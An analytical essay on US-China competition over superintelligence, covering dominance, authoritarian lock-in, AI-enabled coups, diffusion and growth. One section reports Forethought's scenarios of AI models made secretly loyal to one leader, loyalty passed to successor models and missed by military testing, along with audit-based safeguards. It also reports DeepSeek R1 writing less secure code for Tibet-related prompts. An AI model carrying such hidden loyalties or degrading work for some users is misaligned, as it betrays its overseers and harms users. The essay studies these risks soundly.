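In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider how an American national project to build superintelligence might end. They oppose such a project and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They ask which weapons would be decisive, whether destroying other countries' nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and how those countries might retaliate. They also ask whether America could win peacefully, perhaps by demonstrating its AI's abilities and credibly promising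 not to attack and to share the benefits. They suggest that if the project sought a specific capability, it might not need to build a full superintelligence, and so would run less risk of losing control.

They leave open what would happen after victory, including how little the winner could interfere in other countries and still keep the world stable. To find secret projects, the winner might track chips, monitor electricity use near data centres, or look for AI experts who had suddenly stopped publishing.

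Stopping rivals from building dangerous AI would become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make it possible to build dangerous AI without huge data centres. If the compute needed for a given ability continued to halve every four and a half months, a model that took 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in three years. At first the winner might need to watch only a few dozen sites, but later it might have to watch thousands of ordinary buildings, including some in friendly countries. A superintelligence could help with the surveillance, but only if the winner was willing to spy on almost everyone indefinitely.

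The first country might decide that lasting dominance was not worth the trouble. Delaney distinguishes between an advantage that lets a country achieve its aims and one that lets it do so while losing almost nothing. Even if America could defeat China, a war would divert resources from American growth and end profitable trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could destroy American cities.

The AI might also refuse to help the first country dominate others. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney suggests that a superintelligence unwilling to disempower other nations would be a strong safeguard against domination. Its developers could train it to refuse, but a government seeking dominance could order them to train a version that would obey.

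## If one country controlled a superintelligence, how different would the future be?

If one country overcame every obstacle to lasting dominance and kept control of its AI, its government could decide how everyone on Earth lived, perhaps for thousands of years. Washington might use that power far better than Beijing, as American politicians tend to assume, but the two governments' behavior today is not enough to show it. This is because a superintelligence would remove some of the reasons governments have for mistreating people, and an American one might obey a single person rather than the American public.

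### Would almost any ruler do?

In the Astral Codex Ten essay on technology races, Scott Alexander argues that it would hardly matter who controlled a superintelligence. He sees no reason for Xi Jinping to use one to put people in camps, as people who fear a Chinese superintelligence worry he might. In his view, Xi sent the Uyghurs to camps because he was afraid they would revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. Such a ruler would also have no reason to be greedy. If machines could make whatever anyone asked for, and there were enough star systems for everyone, he would give up almost nothing by letting people live as they pleased.

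Alexander's only condition is that the ruler not be a sadist, and he admits that his argument depends heavily on it. The ruler would not have to be generous or believe in democracy. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet the condition, and that the people who don't are far from the leading AI projects. He expects some political disputes to survive, such as who gets the nearest stars, when people may have children, and whether they may wire their brains for permanent pleasure. He would be content to let any existing institution settle them.

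The argument applies only once the ruler is completely safe and everyone can be rich. A government might get excellent AI surveillance several years before that. During those years it would still fear its people and would have much better tools for controlling them.

### Do secure rulers relax?

If fear causes repression, rulers should become gentler as they become safer, but Stalin and Mao did not grow gentler as their power grew. By the end of 1936 Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals, and over the next two years his police shot about 680,000 people, many of whom had confessed under torture to treason they had not committed. Both governments did become gentler, but under new rulers. The Soviet Union released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death in 1953, and China became much freer after Mao died in 1976.

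Althaus, Harris and colleagues point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. North Korea's government, in power since 1948, still runs political prison camps, and nearly half of the country's people are malnourished.

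Alexander could reply that none of these rulers was safe. Stalin feared a German invasion, which came in 1941, and any dictator has to worry about his own bodyguards. That is a fair reply, and it means we cannot learn from history what an invulnerable ruler would do. But Stalin also feared plots that did not exist. Even if a superintelligence assured a ruler like him that nobody was conspiring, he might still order it to keep looking for plots.

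### What would people still fight about?

The same post also tests the abundance argument by sorting the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, excluding accidental famines, by motive. It attributes one, King Leopold's rule in the Congo, mainly to greed, and another, the First World War, mainly to rivalry between great powers. It considers fanatical ideology a major cause of the other eight, which include the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. It defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win.

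Wealth and safety might have prevented the atrocities in the Congo, but they seem less likely to have satisfied Hitler. The classification involves many judgement calls, as the authors say, and hardship and insecurity helped bring several of the fanatics to power. Even so, it suggests that Alexander's list of two motives, fear and scarcity, omits an important one.

In a reply to a reader, Althaus suggests that differences in ultimate values might matter more in a rich world than they do now. Much of today's politics concerns how to create jobs or make things affordable. If AI solved those problems, the remaining disagreements would be about what is good in itself, and those can be the hardest to settle. He also expects more competition for status, which not everyone can have no matter how much is produced.

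People value some things because they are unique, and abundance cannot provide more of them. A superintelligence could build a perfect copy of Jerusalem's Temple Mount on another planet, but Jews and Muslims would probably not accept it in place of the original. Beijing wants Taiwan, and would presumably not settle for an equally large island somewhere else.

Alexander's best answer is that people who disagree could live far apart. That would satisfy people who only wanted to be left alone, but not a ruler who minded how others lived, and such a ruler need not be a sadist. China limited most urban couples to one child for about 35 years, mainly because the government worried that the population would outgrow the economy, not because it wanted to hurt anyone. Abundance might have prevented that particular policy. But the government also believed it was entitled to decide how many children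 people had, and Alexander expects that people will still have to settle when someone may have children.

### How good would a Chinese-led future be?

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Oscar Delaney tries to imagine a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party. He is not American, and he wonders whether he prefers an American lead only because he has American friends and comes from a similar culture. So he starts with the usual objections to the Party and asks whether they would still apply in that future.

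Delaney thinks several of the usual harms of authoritarian rule would lessen. A government that everyone knew to be invincible could tolerate protests and rude speeches because they would pose no threat. Tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to monitor what people thought. Central planning has produced disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, but a superintelligence might plan an economy well enough to avoid them. Delaney calls the persecution of minorities deeply tragic but expects it to affect a tiny share of the trillions of people who might one day live. He takes a fairly utilitarian view, counting everyone's welfare equally. A reader who thinks that freedom or the survival of a culture matters in its own right would judge the same future more harshly.

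Delaney is not confident that the Party would loosen its control. He notes that entrenched regimes have rarely done so, and that free speech is worth little if it can never change anything. He still tentatively expects the average person in a Chinese-led future to have a fairly good life.

Delaney's main worry is that the future would be much less good than it could have been. Over the past few centuries, people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West. If there are more moral discoveries to make, a society where people can argue freely is more likely to make them than one that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. He blames the Party's system of government rather than Chinese values, because Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is far more pluralistic.

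An example with invented numbers shows how much this worry matters. Suppose a comfortable Chinese-led future is worth 50 points, while an American-led future has a 90% chance of being worth 60 and a 10% chance of becoming extraordinary, worth 1,000. The American-led future then has an expected value of 154, which is 104 points higher, and 95 of those points come from the 10% chance. Someone who doubts that life could get much better than comfortable, free and long would put the difference at about 10 points. Delaney and Alexander therefore disagree more about how much better life could get than about how a secure Chinese government would treat people.

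The West might also lose its advantage. Moral change in America has depended on newspapers, churches, courts and mass movements, which had influence partly because the government needed people's votes and work. A government with a superintelligence might need neither. Delaney's evidence on animals is also mixed. He thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, but he concedes that American factory farming is awful, and Buddhists in China were thinking about animal suffering long before most Western philosophers.

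### The survey on eternal punishment

Delaney notes that the moral philosophies he admires are more common in the West. One reader replied that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also more common there. That belief would be alarming in someone who controlled a superintelligence, which might be able to keep people alive and in pain for as long as its owner wanted.

Another commenter had relevant data from a survey he had helped to run, in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. Althaus, Harris and colleagues, who present the survey in full in the same post, asked people in six countries whether they agreed with three statements, including that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people". Respondents counted as consistent endorsers if they agreed with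 a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met this standard on the statement about creating hell, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion does not explain the pattern in any simple way, since most people in China are not religious and most people in Pakistan are Muslim.

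The results are weak evidence about the difference between America and China. They cover only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed, because the rest failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or contradicted themselves. Excluding these people hardly changed the share of consistent endorsers, because someone clicking at random would rarely meet all the conditions for being counted as one. But it greatly changed the answers to single questions. Before the exclusions, a quarter of the Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of all people deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, a quarter said at least 10%. Some careless answers probably remain, and there may be more of them in the Chinese sample.

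If the 1,084 people were spread evenly over the six countries, there would be about 180 from each, and each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points either way. The gap between the Chinese and American figures is about that size. According to the paper, the online samples were also not representative, the translations may have differed in meaning, and people often answer abstract questions without thinking about what they would actually do.

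The survey also asked members of the public, who would not be giving the orders. It counts against Alexander's argument because wanting to create hell was only modestly correlated with sadism (about 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so a person can want others to suffer forever out of a sense of justice. If even a few per cent of people really hold this view, his low bar excludes more potential rulers than he suggests, including some Americans.

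### What would an American-led future be like?

If an American superintelligence ruled the world, about 96% of people would have no vote in American elections. Americans might keep their courts and free press, while everyone else depended on American goodwill.

The American record abroad offers some reassurance. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer the world, and even at the height of its power after the Cold War it left hostile governments in place in North Korea and Iran. But it also backed coups against elected governments in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it has never been as dominant as the United States was, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would act with more power.

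American leaders have also been more willing than Chinese leaders to treat their values as universal. If the United States led, it might therefore do more to protect dissidents in foreign dictatorships, but also more to reshape societies that wanted to stay as they were. If China led, it might let distant countries keep their own customs as long as they did not oppose Beijing, which would be a relief to some of their people and a disaster for others.

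It is also unclear who would share the wealth. The United States is one of the richest countries but has a weaker safety net than most other rich democracies, which suggests that wealth is not shared automatically. China's leaders talk of "common prosperity" and have humbled several billionaires, but their welfare state is also thin. If Alexander is right about how much wealth there would be, even a very stingy government could make everyone on Earth comfortable with a tiny fraction of its output, if it wanted to.

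For most people outside both countries, an American-led future still looks somewhat better, because American institutions make it easier for critics to expose a mistake and for a later government to correct it. This advantage would disappear if the first decisions became permanent.

### Could later generations change course?

Autocracies have often changed because the autocrat died. Deng Xiaoping could not have begun his reforms while Mao was in charge. A superintelligence might end this way of correcting mistakes, either by keeping the ruler alive or by carrying out the ruler's wishes after death. The result would be lock-in, and the ruler's opinions on children, religion or the rights of conscious machines (if such machines are possible) might still govern people a million years later.

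Lock-in makes the disputes that remain in Alexander's account far more important. It may not matter much whether Congress or the Party decides how many children people can have this century, but it could matter enormously if nobody could ever change the decision.

An American lock-in could be terrible too. If the United States had built an obedient superintelligence in 1850 and ordered it to preserve the existing social order forever, the superintelligence would have preserved slavery. America's advantage is that its constitution lets people change the rules and remove their rulers, so a superintelligence that faithfully upheld the constitution would leave much of the future open. A Chinese government could also order its AI to let later generations reconsider, but it would have to choose to give up power it had just made permanent.

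A democracy that keeps the future open could still become a dictatorship, and with a superintelligence the dictatorship might be permanent. If the chance of this were 1% in every four-year presidential term, it would be more likely than not to happen within 280 years. To keep its advantage over the very long run, a democracy would have to reduce that risk almost to zero, perhaps with the help of AI that refused to help anyone seize power.

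### How could AI replace a ruler's enforcers?

Dictators depend on people who can refuse to obey, as Aschenbrenner assumed in his argument about repression. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that these people include civil servants and ordinary workers as well as soldiers.

Soldiers and security forces sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. But refusal is unreliable protection. When Chinese leaders sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops, but the Party replaced him and other soldiers opened fire.

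AI could remove even this protection by doing the work of officials as well as that of soldiers and police. Officials could then no longer leak documents or delay orders. Once AI could also do most other work, a general strike would do the ruler little harm. Forethought adds that the ruler could then replace even the supporters who had helped with the takeover.

Surveillance would become cheaper and more thorough. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch 16 million, and they could still read only some of the mail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines an AI that reads everyone's messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He also worries about personalised propaganda, in which an AI companion gradually changes the opinions of someone it has talked to for years.

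This affects the abundance argument in three ways. A ruler who needed no enforcers would be safer, and so would have less reason to repress anyone. But repression would also take almost no effort, so a much weaker reason would be enough. Today a government that dislikes a harmless sect has to decide whether repressing it is worth the police time. With enough AI, a mild dislike might be enough for the government to act. The ruler would also no longer need healthy, educated workers to pay for the army, which has been one of the more dependable reasons for dictators to look after their people.

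One of Anthropic's arguments against letting the Chinese Communist Party lead in AI is that rulers with AI would no longer need human enforcers. The argument is strongest against the Party because it already runs a large surveillance state. But an American ruler with AI could do without human enforcers just as easily.

### Who in the country would hold the power?

So far, "America" and "China" have meant whole countries, but a superintelligence would take orders from particular people. Forethought describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

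Officials might openly build AI that is loyal to one leader. For example, an army worried about a rival might rush to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the president. If nobody had specified which should come first, the robots might carry out an illegal order from the president.

A chief executive could replace a laboratory's engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which would eventually run the army's drones. The army would test the models it bought, but it might not have an AI good enough to detect the loyalty.

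A few executives or officials might keep the best model for themselves and use it to stage a coup. If AI research had accelerated, a model only months ahead of its rivals could be far better at hacking and planning. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

All three depend on AI much more advanced than today's, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely heavily on it. Forethought gives no probability for such a coup, but thinks precautions could make the risk very low. It recommends that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to take over.

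These dangers do not depend on the country's political system, and a coup could replace the Chinese leadership as easily as the American one. Whoever took over the leading country might also gain its dominance over the rest of the world, in which case a larger national lead would make power there more valuable to seize.

### Amodei's warning about democracies

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked the groups he was most worried about. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He says the world needs democracies to fight autocracies, but that, like an immune system, they can turn on what they protect. He notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

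He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. The US Constitution restricts searches, but he thinks it might still allow the government to record every conversation in a public street. AI could then use the recordings to work out each citizen's loyalties. He is less sure what limits to set on autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them. His main fear is that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

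Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay was worth reading more for its remedies than its warnings. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* was more sceptical. It noted that Anthropic then had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense and supplied its models to classified networks through partners. One partner was the data company Palantir, whose software immigration officers used to track down migrants. This did not clearly break Amodei's rules, but The Decoder thought Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

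Amodei's remedies also conflict with his goals. He wants a coalition of democracies to have AI powerful enough to contain every autocracy. A government with that much power abroad could use it at home too, and it would be hard to give the weapons to the state without giving them to whoever was running it.

### Would nationalisation help?

The US government might take over the leading AI companies before any of them built a superintelligence. Forethought notes that a government could want a single project in order to keep out spies or pool scarce chips, and that a congressional commission has already recommended something similar. The government seems very unlikely to let a private company keep sole control of something it regarded as more powerful than nuclear weapons.

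Nationalisation would transfer power from unelected executives to officials who answer to voters, at least in theory. It would also put all the best AI in one place. When several companies have similar models, each can help expose or resist another's attempt to seize power, and a president who wants an illegal favour has to find a company willing to grant it. With one national project, the president might only need to appoint a willing person to run it. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI unless reducing other risks requires it, and to design any central project so that its head could not use it for a coup.

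Courts might limit a takeover. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority, and he gave the mills back. A president with an obedient superintelligence might be less willing to comply.

### The state and its present government

The person in charge of an American superintelligence would be whoever was president, or whoever ran the company that built it, when it arrived. The next presidential inauguration is on 20 January 2029, so superintelligences built in December 2028 and February 2029 might belong to presidents with very different ideas about what to do with them. People who prefer an American superintelligence often have in mind the United States of the past 50 or 80 years, with its elections and written rights, rather than a particular leader.

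The same is true of China. In 2005 its leaders shared power and replaced the top leader about every ten years. Xi has since taken much more power for himself, and in 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. In 2035 the Party might be run in either of these ways, or some other way.

The United States still has an advantage here, because its president faces independent courts, opposition politicians, state governments and a press he does not control. But that holds only if those checks survive until the superintelligence exists and keep working afterwards.

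### How much would the stake shrink?

The earlier example used invented values for futures in which people keep control of the AI: 100 if America is first and 80 if China is. Suppose the 100 applies only if America's democratic checks hold, and that otherwise one person or a small group takes over. Among these futures, how much it matters which country is first then depends on how likely the checks are to hold and how the new rulers would compare with the Chinese Communist Party.

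| Chance that American checks hold | Stake if the new rulers are as good as the Party (80) | Stake if they are worse (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | −16 |

If the people who seized power in America would be no worse than the Chinese Communist Party, it is always at least slightly better for America to build superintelligence first. If they would be worse, America loses this advantage once the chance that its checks on power hold falls to 50%. They might be worse, because a coup selects for people who are willing to break the law for power, and because the Party has a large organisation to hold together, which might restrain its leader a little.

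China might also improve. Taiwan was a dictatorship until the 1980s and is now a democracy. If there were a 20% chance that a Chinese-led world would liberalise in the same way and be worth 100, the expected value of China being first would rise from 80 to 84, and every figure in the table would fall by 4.

In the last column, raising the chance that American checks on power hold from 50% to 75% adds 10 points, half the 20-point gap between a democratic American future and a Chinese one. Americans could therefore do a lot of good by making a coup harder, whether or not China was close behind.

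## If AI spreads gradually, what does being first buy?

In a slow takeoff, the first country to build AGI would have imitators within months or years, so it could not use the technology to rule the world. It might still gain money, customers and influence, but Scott Alexander doubts that these gains would matter much. He points out in his Astral Codex Ten essay on technology races that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity without making America dominant. Computers came from a long series of small improvements, many of them British or American, yet Taiwan is now the centre of chip manufacturing. In both cases, he says, some inventors did well but the balance of power between countries hardly changed.

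His examples come from a period when several rich countries were close enough to copy one another. Britain had a longer lead in the first Industrial Revolution, and that lead did bring it power. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. In the First Opium War, which began in 1839, the British iron steamship *Nemesis* went up Chinese rivers and destroyed war junks that could do little to stop it. China had to hand over Hong Kong. By 1920 Britain ruled roughly a quarter of the world's people.

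Steam power does not explain all of this. Britain already had a very strong navy, and the East India Company took control of Bengal before England had many factories. American and German industry had caught up with Britain's by the end of the nineteenth century, but Britain's lead lasted long enough to matter a great deal to the people it conquered. India did not become independent until 1947. Alexander is right that all developed countries now have electricity, but hundreds of millions of people elsewhere still lack it.

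### Is it better to invent a technology or to use it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology by using it throughout its economy, regardless of who invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more useful. According to the more established leading-sector theory, power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1880s.

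Ding's explanation depends on ordinary engineers. A few brilliant people can invent a machine, but thousands of factories can use it only if they can find people to install, adapt and repair it. A country that trains many such engineers spreads the technology faster, so its productivity rises in most industries instead of one or two. Over decades, it becomes richer and stronger than its rivals.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses his three main historical cases. In Britain, mechanics' institutes held night lectures and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and businessmen, which helped spread machinery across many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the star chemists, but American manufacturers made wider use of machine tools, interchangeable parts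 and basic chemical processes. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the rest of the American economy and helped produce the boom of the 1990s.

Britain led in both inventing and using new machines, so its rise fits either theory. Germany and Japan are better tests, but Japan may have failed to overtake America for other reasons. David Kang, one of the reviewers, points to its much smaller population and its reluctance to reform. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's now. That makes Japan a serious challenger, but does not show that slow computerisation held it back.

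Daniel Drezner objects that it is easier to identify a general-purpose technology afterwards than in advance, and he thinks the benefits arrive too slowly for politicians to make much use of the theory. Factory productivity surged about 40 years after the first electric power stations opened. If AI took as long, a three-month lead in models would be less than 1% of that time, and a country could easily waste it by training too few people.

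Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, however, ask whether AI could drive its own adoption by replacing workers. If AI could install itself in factories, a country could adopt it without first training engineers, and adoption would depend more on chips, electricity and robots. Ding's historical cases would then be a poorer guide, and the country with the best models might benefit sooner.

### Who is better placed to use AI?

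Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because its software engineering skills are more widespread and its companies have been quicker to adopt earlier kinds of software. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

Falling prices help countries that arrive late. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

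If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million on the newest AI would cost about $77,000 a year later and $6,000 the year after that. The leading country would have better AI by then, but the old AI would still be good enough for many jobs, such as translating forms. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of ability appears, by 66% in the first quarter compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, the profit from being first to any particular ability is short-lived.

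The 13-fold figure is an average, and other estimates vary greatly with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual price falls from about threefold on one mathematics test to as much as a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Readers of Roodman and Bye's post add that investors are subsidising today's prices, and that the cost of checking AI's work probably falls much more slowly.

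Chinese companies make catching up even easier by giving away many of their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led in weekly use for 30 weeks in a row up to late November on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, because many businesses buy directly from the developers.

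Neither the United States nor China has an obvious lead in everyday use of AI. Generative AI has reached 28.3% of Americans. In China, the chatbot Doubao alone has about 380 million monthly users, more than a quarter of the population, according to Zhang (张) in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. These figures count people who have tried a product or use it regularly, but a company can give chatbots to thousands of employees with hardly any rise in output.

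America spends far more than China on the data centres that run AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that 13 large Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure this year, compared with about $800 billion in American data centres. One reason is a shortage of chips. Another is that China's big technology companies get much of their cash from shopping and advertising, and Chinese households are spending cautiously.

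China is stronger in the physical economy. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined. It accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Its suppliers can also make robot parts cheaply. Fortune (2026) reports that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, earned an adjusted profit of about $87 million, while many robotics companies elsewhere lose money.

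So America seems better placed to use AI in office work such as programming, law and finance, and China to use it in factories and construction. America's chips and investment should matter more if most of the gains come from office work. But if most come from physical work, China could gain more from AI even if American laboratories reached every milestone first.

### What would the first country still gain?

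The most obvious gain is profit, some of which the government can tax. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that six leading Chinese companies together have about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Zhang puts annualized revenue at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Together, that is about a third of 1% of American GDP. If the two companies kept a fifth of it as profit and paid the 21% federal tax, the government would collect about $4 billion, less than a thousandth of its revenue. Profits would matter far more if American AI took over a large share of the world's office work.

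Companies that give their models away find it harder to profit from them. On 26 August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it at half price. A day later, twelve competitors were also selling access to it, and some soon charged less than Zhipu. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Zhang also cites an estimate that DeepSeek receives only 8% of what customers spend on its models.

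American companies still do better where customers pay more. Writing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that money and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%, according to OpenRouter figures in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, a report on a Chinese state website (Chen 陈, 2026).

A country might gain more lasting influence by exporting a whole AI system, including chips, data centres, models and applications. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote such American packages. Huawei sells Chinese chips and data centres abroad and distributes DeepSeek's models across Africa, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. A tax office that had built its records around one system would find it expensive to switch, even if another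 country later offered a better model.

Technical standards can have a similar effect. Britain's early lead in railways helped make its track gauge the world's most common, and it remains so today. British locomotive makers benefited for a few decades, but foreign companies learned to build trains for the same track. In AI, many programmers use Nvidia's tools to write code for its chips, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes extra work. This gives American suppliers an advantage. The railway example suggests that this advantage could outlast America's technical lead without keeping competitors out forever.

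A supplier can also cut its customers off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A country that relied on an American model to run its ports or hospitals would have to worry about losing access to it in a dispute with Washington.

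Open-weight models offer some protection, because the developer cannot recall them. But the developer can still stop releasing new versions, and the customer still needs chips. China may not be a dependable source of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain. To be fully independent, a country would need its own chips, data centres and engineers, which very few could afford.

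### How much do Chinese models censor?

Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the effect is measurable. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and the Cultural Revolution. The model refused about 85% of them, often with a patriotic stock reply. The US government's tests of DeepSeek's models later that year were broadly consistent with this finding.

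Both tests come from American organisations. They use questions likely to provoke censorship, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it. A Brazilian farmer asking about soya prices, for example, would probably never notice it. The models tested are also old now, and newer Chinese models may behave differently.

The training may have less obvious effects too. The American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental result of the political training rather than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a customer in Tibet would be more likely to get insecure code, and would have no easy way to know that the prompt had made it worse.

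Users of an open-weight model can remove some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government bans. Few schools or small businesses could retrain a model themselves, but they can use someone else's version.

American companies can also slant their models. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Journalists reported the problem within hours, and users could switch to several American competitors. Switching between Chinese chatbots would help less, because Chinese censorship applies to every company that serves the Chinese public. That censorship would do the most harm abroad if Chinese models were the only ones people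 could afford.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The gains described so far would make a country richer but not dominant. Forethought asks whether they could compound until one country, without attacking anyone, produced nearly everything.

When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. America's economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it would still be eight times as large in a century. But if AI and robots could do nearly all mental and physical work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would increase its output further. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest.

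Forethought uses this equation for an economy's output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is years since then, and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose the world has two blocs that neither trade nor copy each other's technology. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40. If k is 0.001, they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
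|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first decade, then much faster. The equation gives the bloc infinite output after 16 years and eight months, which is impossible, so the example shows only how a modest difference in growth could become enormous.

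The argument requires growth to keep accelerating until output doubles every couple of years or faster. For that to happen, robots would have to become good enough to build more robots and factories, and supplies of energy and raw materials would have to keep up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

The dominant country or bloc would also have to start with more than half of world output. If America kept its present share of about 25%, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought thinks AI could raise America's share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's eightfold rise. (America's output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, and multiplying that ratio by eight would give it about 73% of the total.) America and its allies already produce more than half, so a bloc of them wouldn't need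 such a rise.

Cutting off trade with the rest of the world would be expensive at first. No country makes advanced chips alone, and America would struggle without the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In a scenario from Forethought, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A government might accept that if it expected to recover quickly, or it might reduce trade gradually, but voters and businesses would have good reason to object.

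Forethought thinks the biggest obstacle to keeping a lead is that other countries would copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did while catching up in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies could make a lot of money by selling AI to a German factory, which might then use it to build better robots in Germany. If Washington banned the sale, a Chinese company might make it instead.

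A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would mostly stop once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. This is a good argument about unreleased software, especially if AI research suddenly sped up, but it is less convincing about robots, since any buyer could take one apart.

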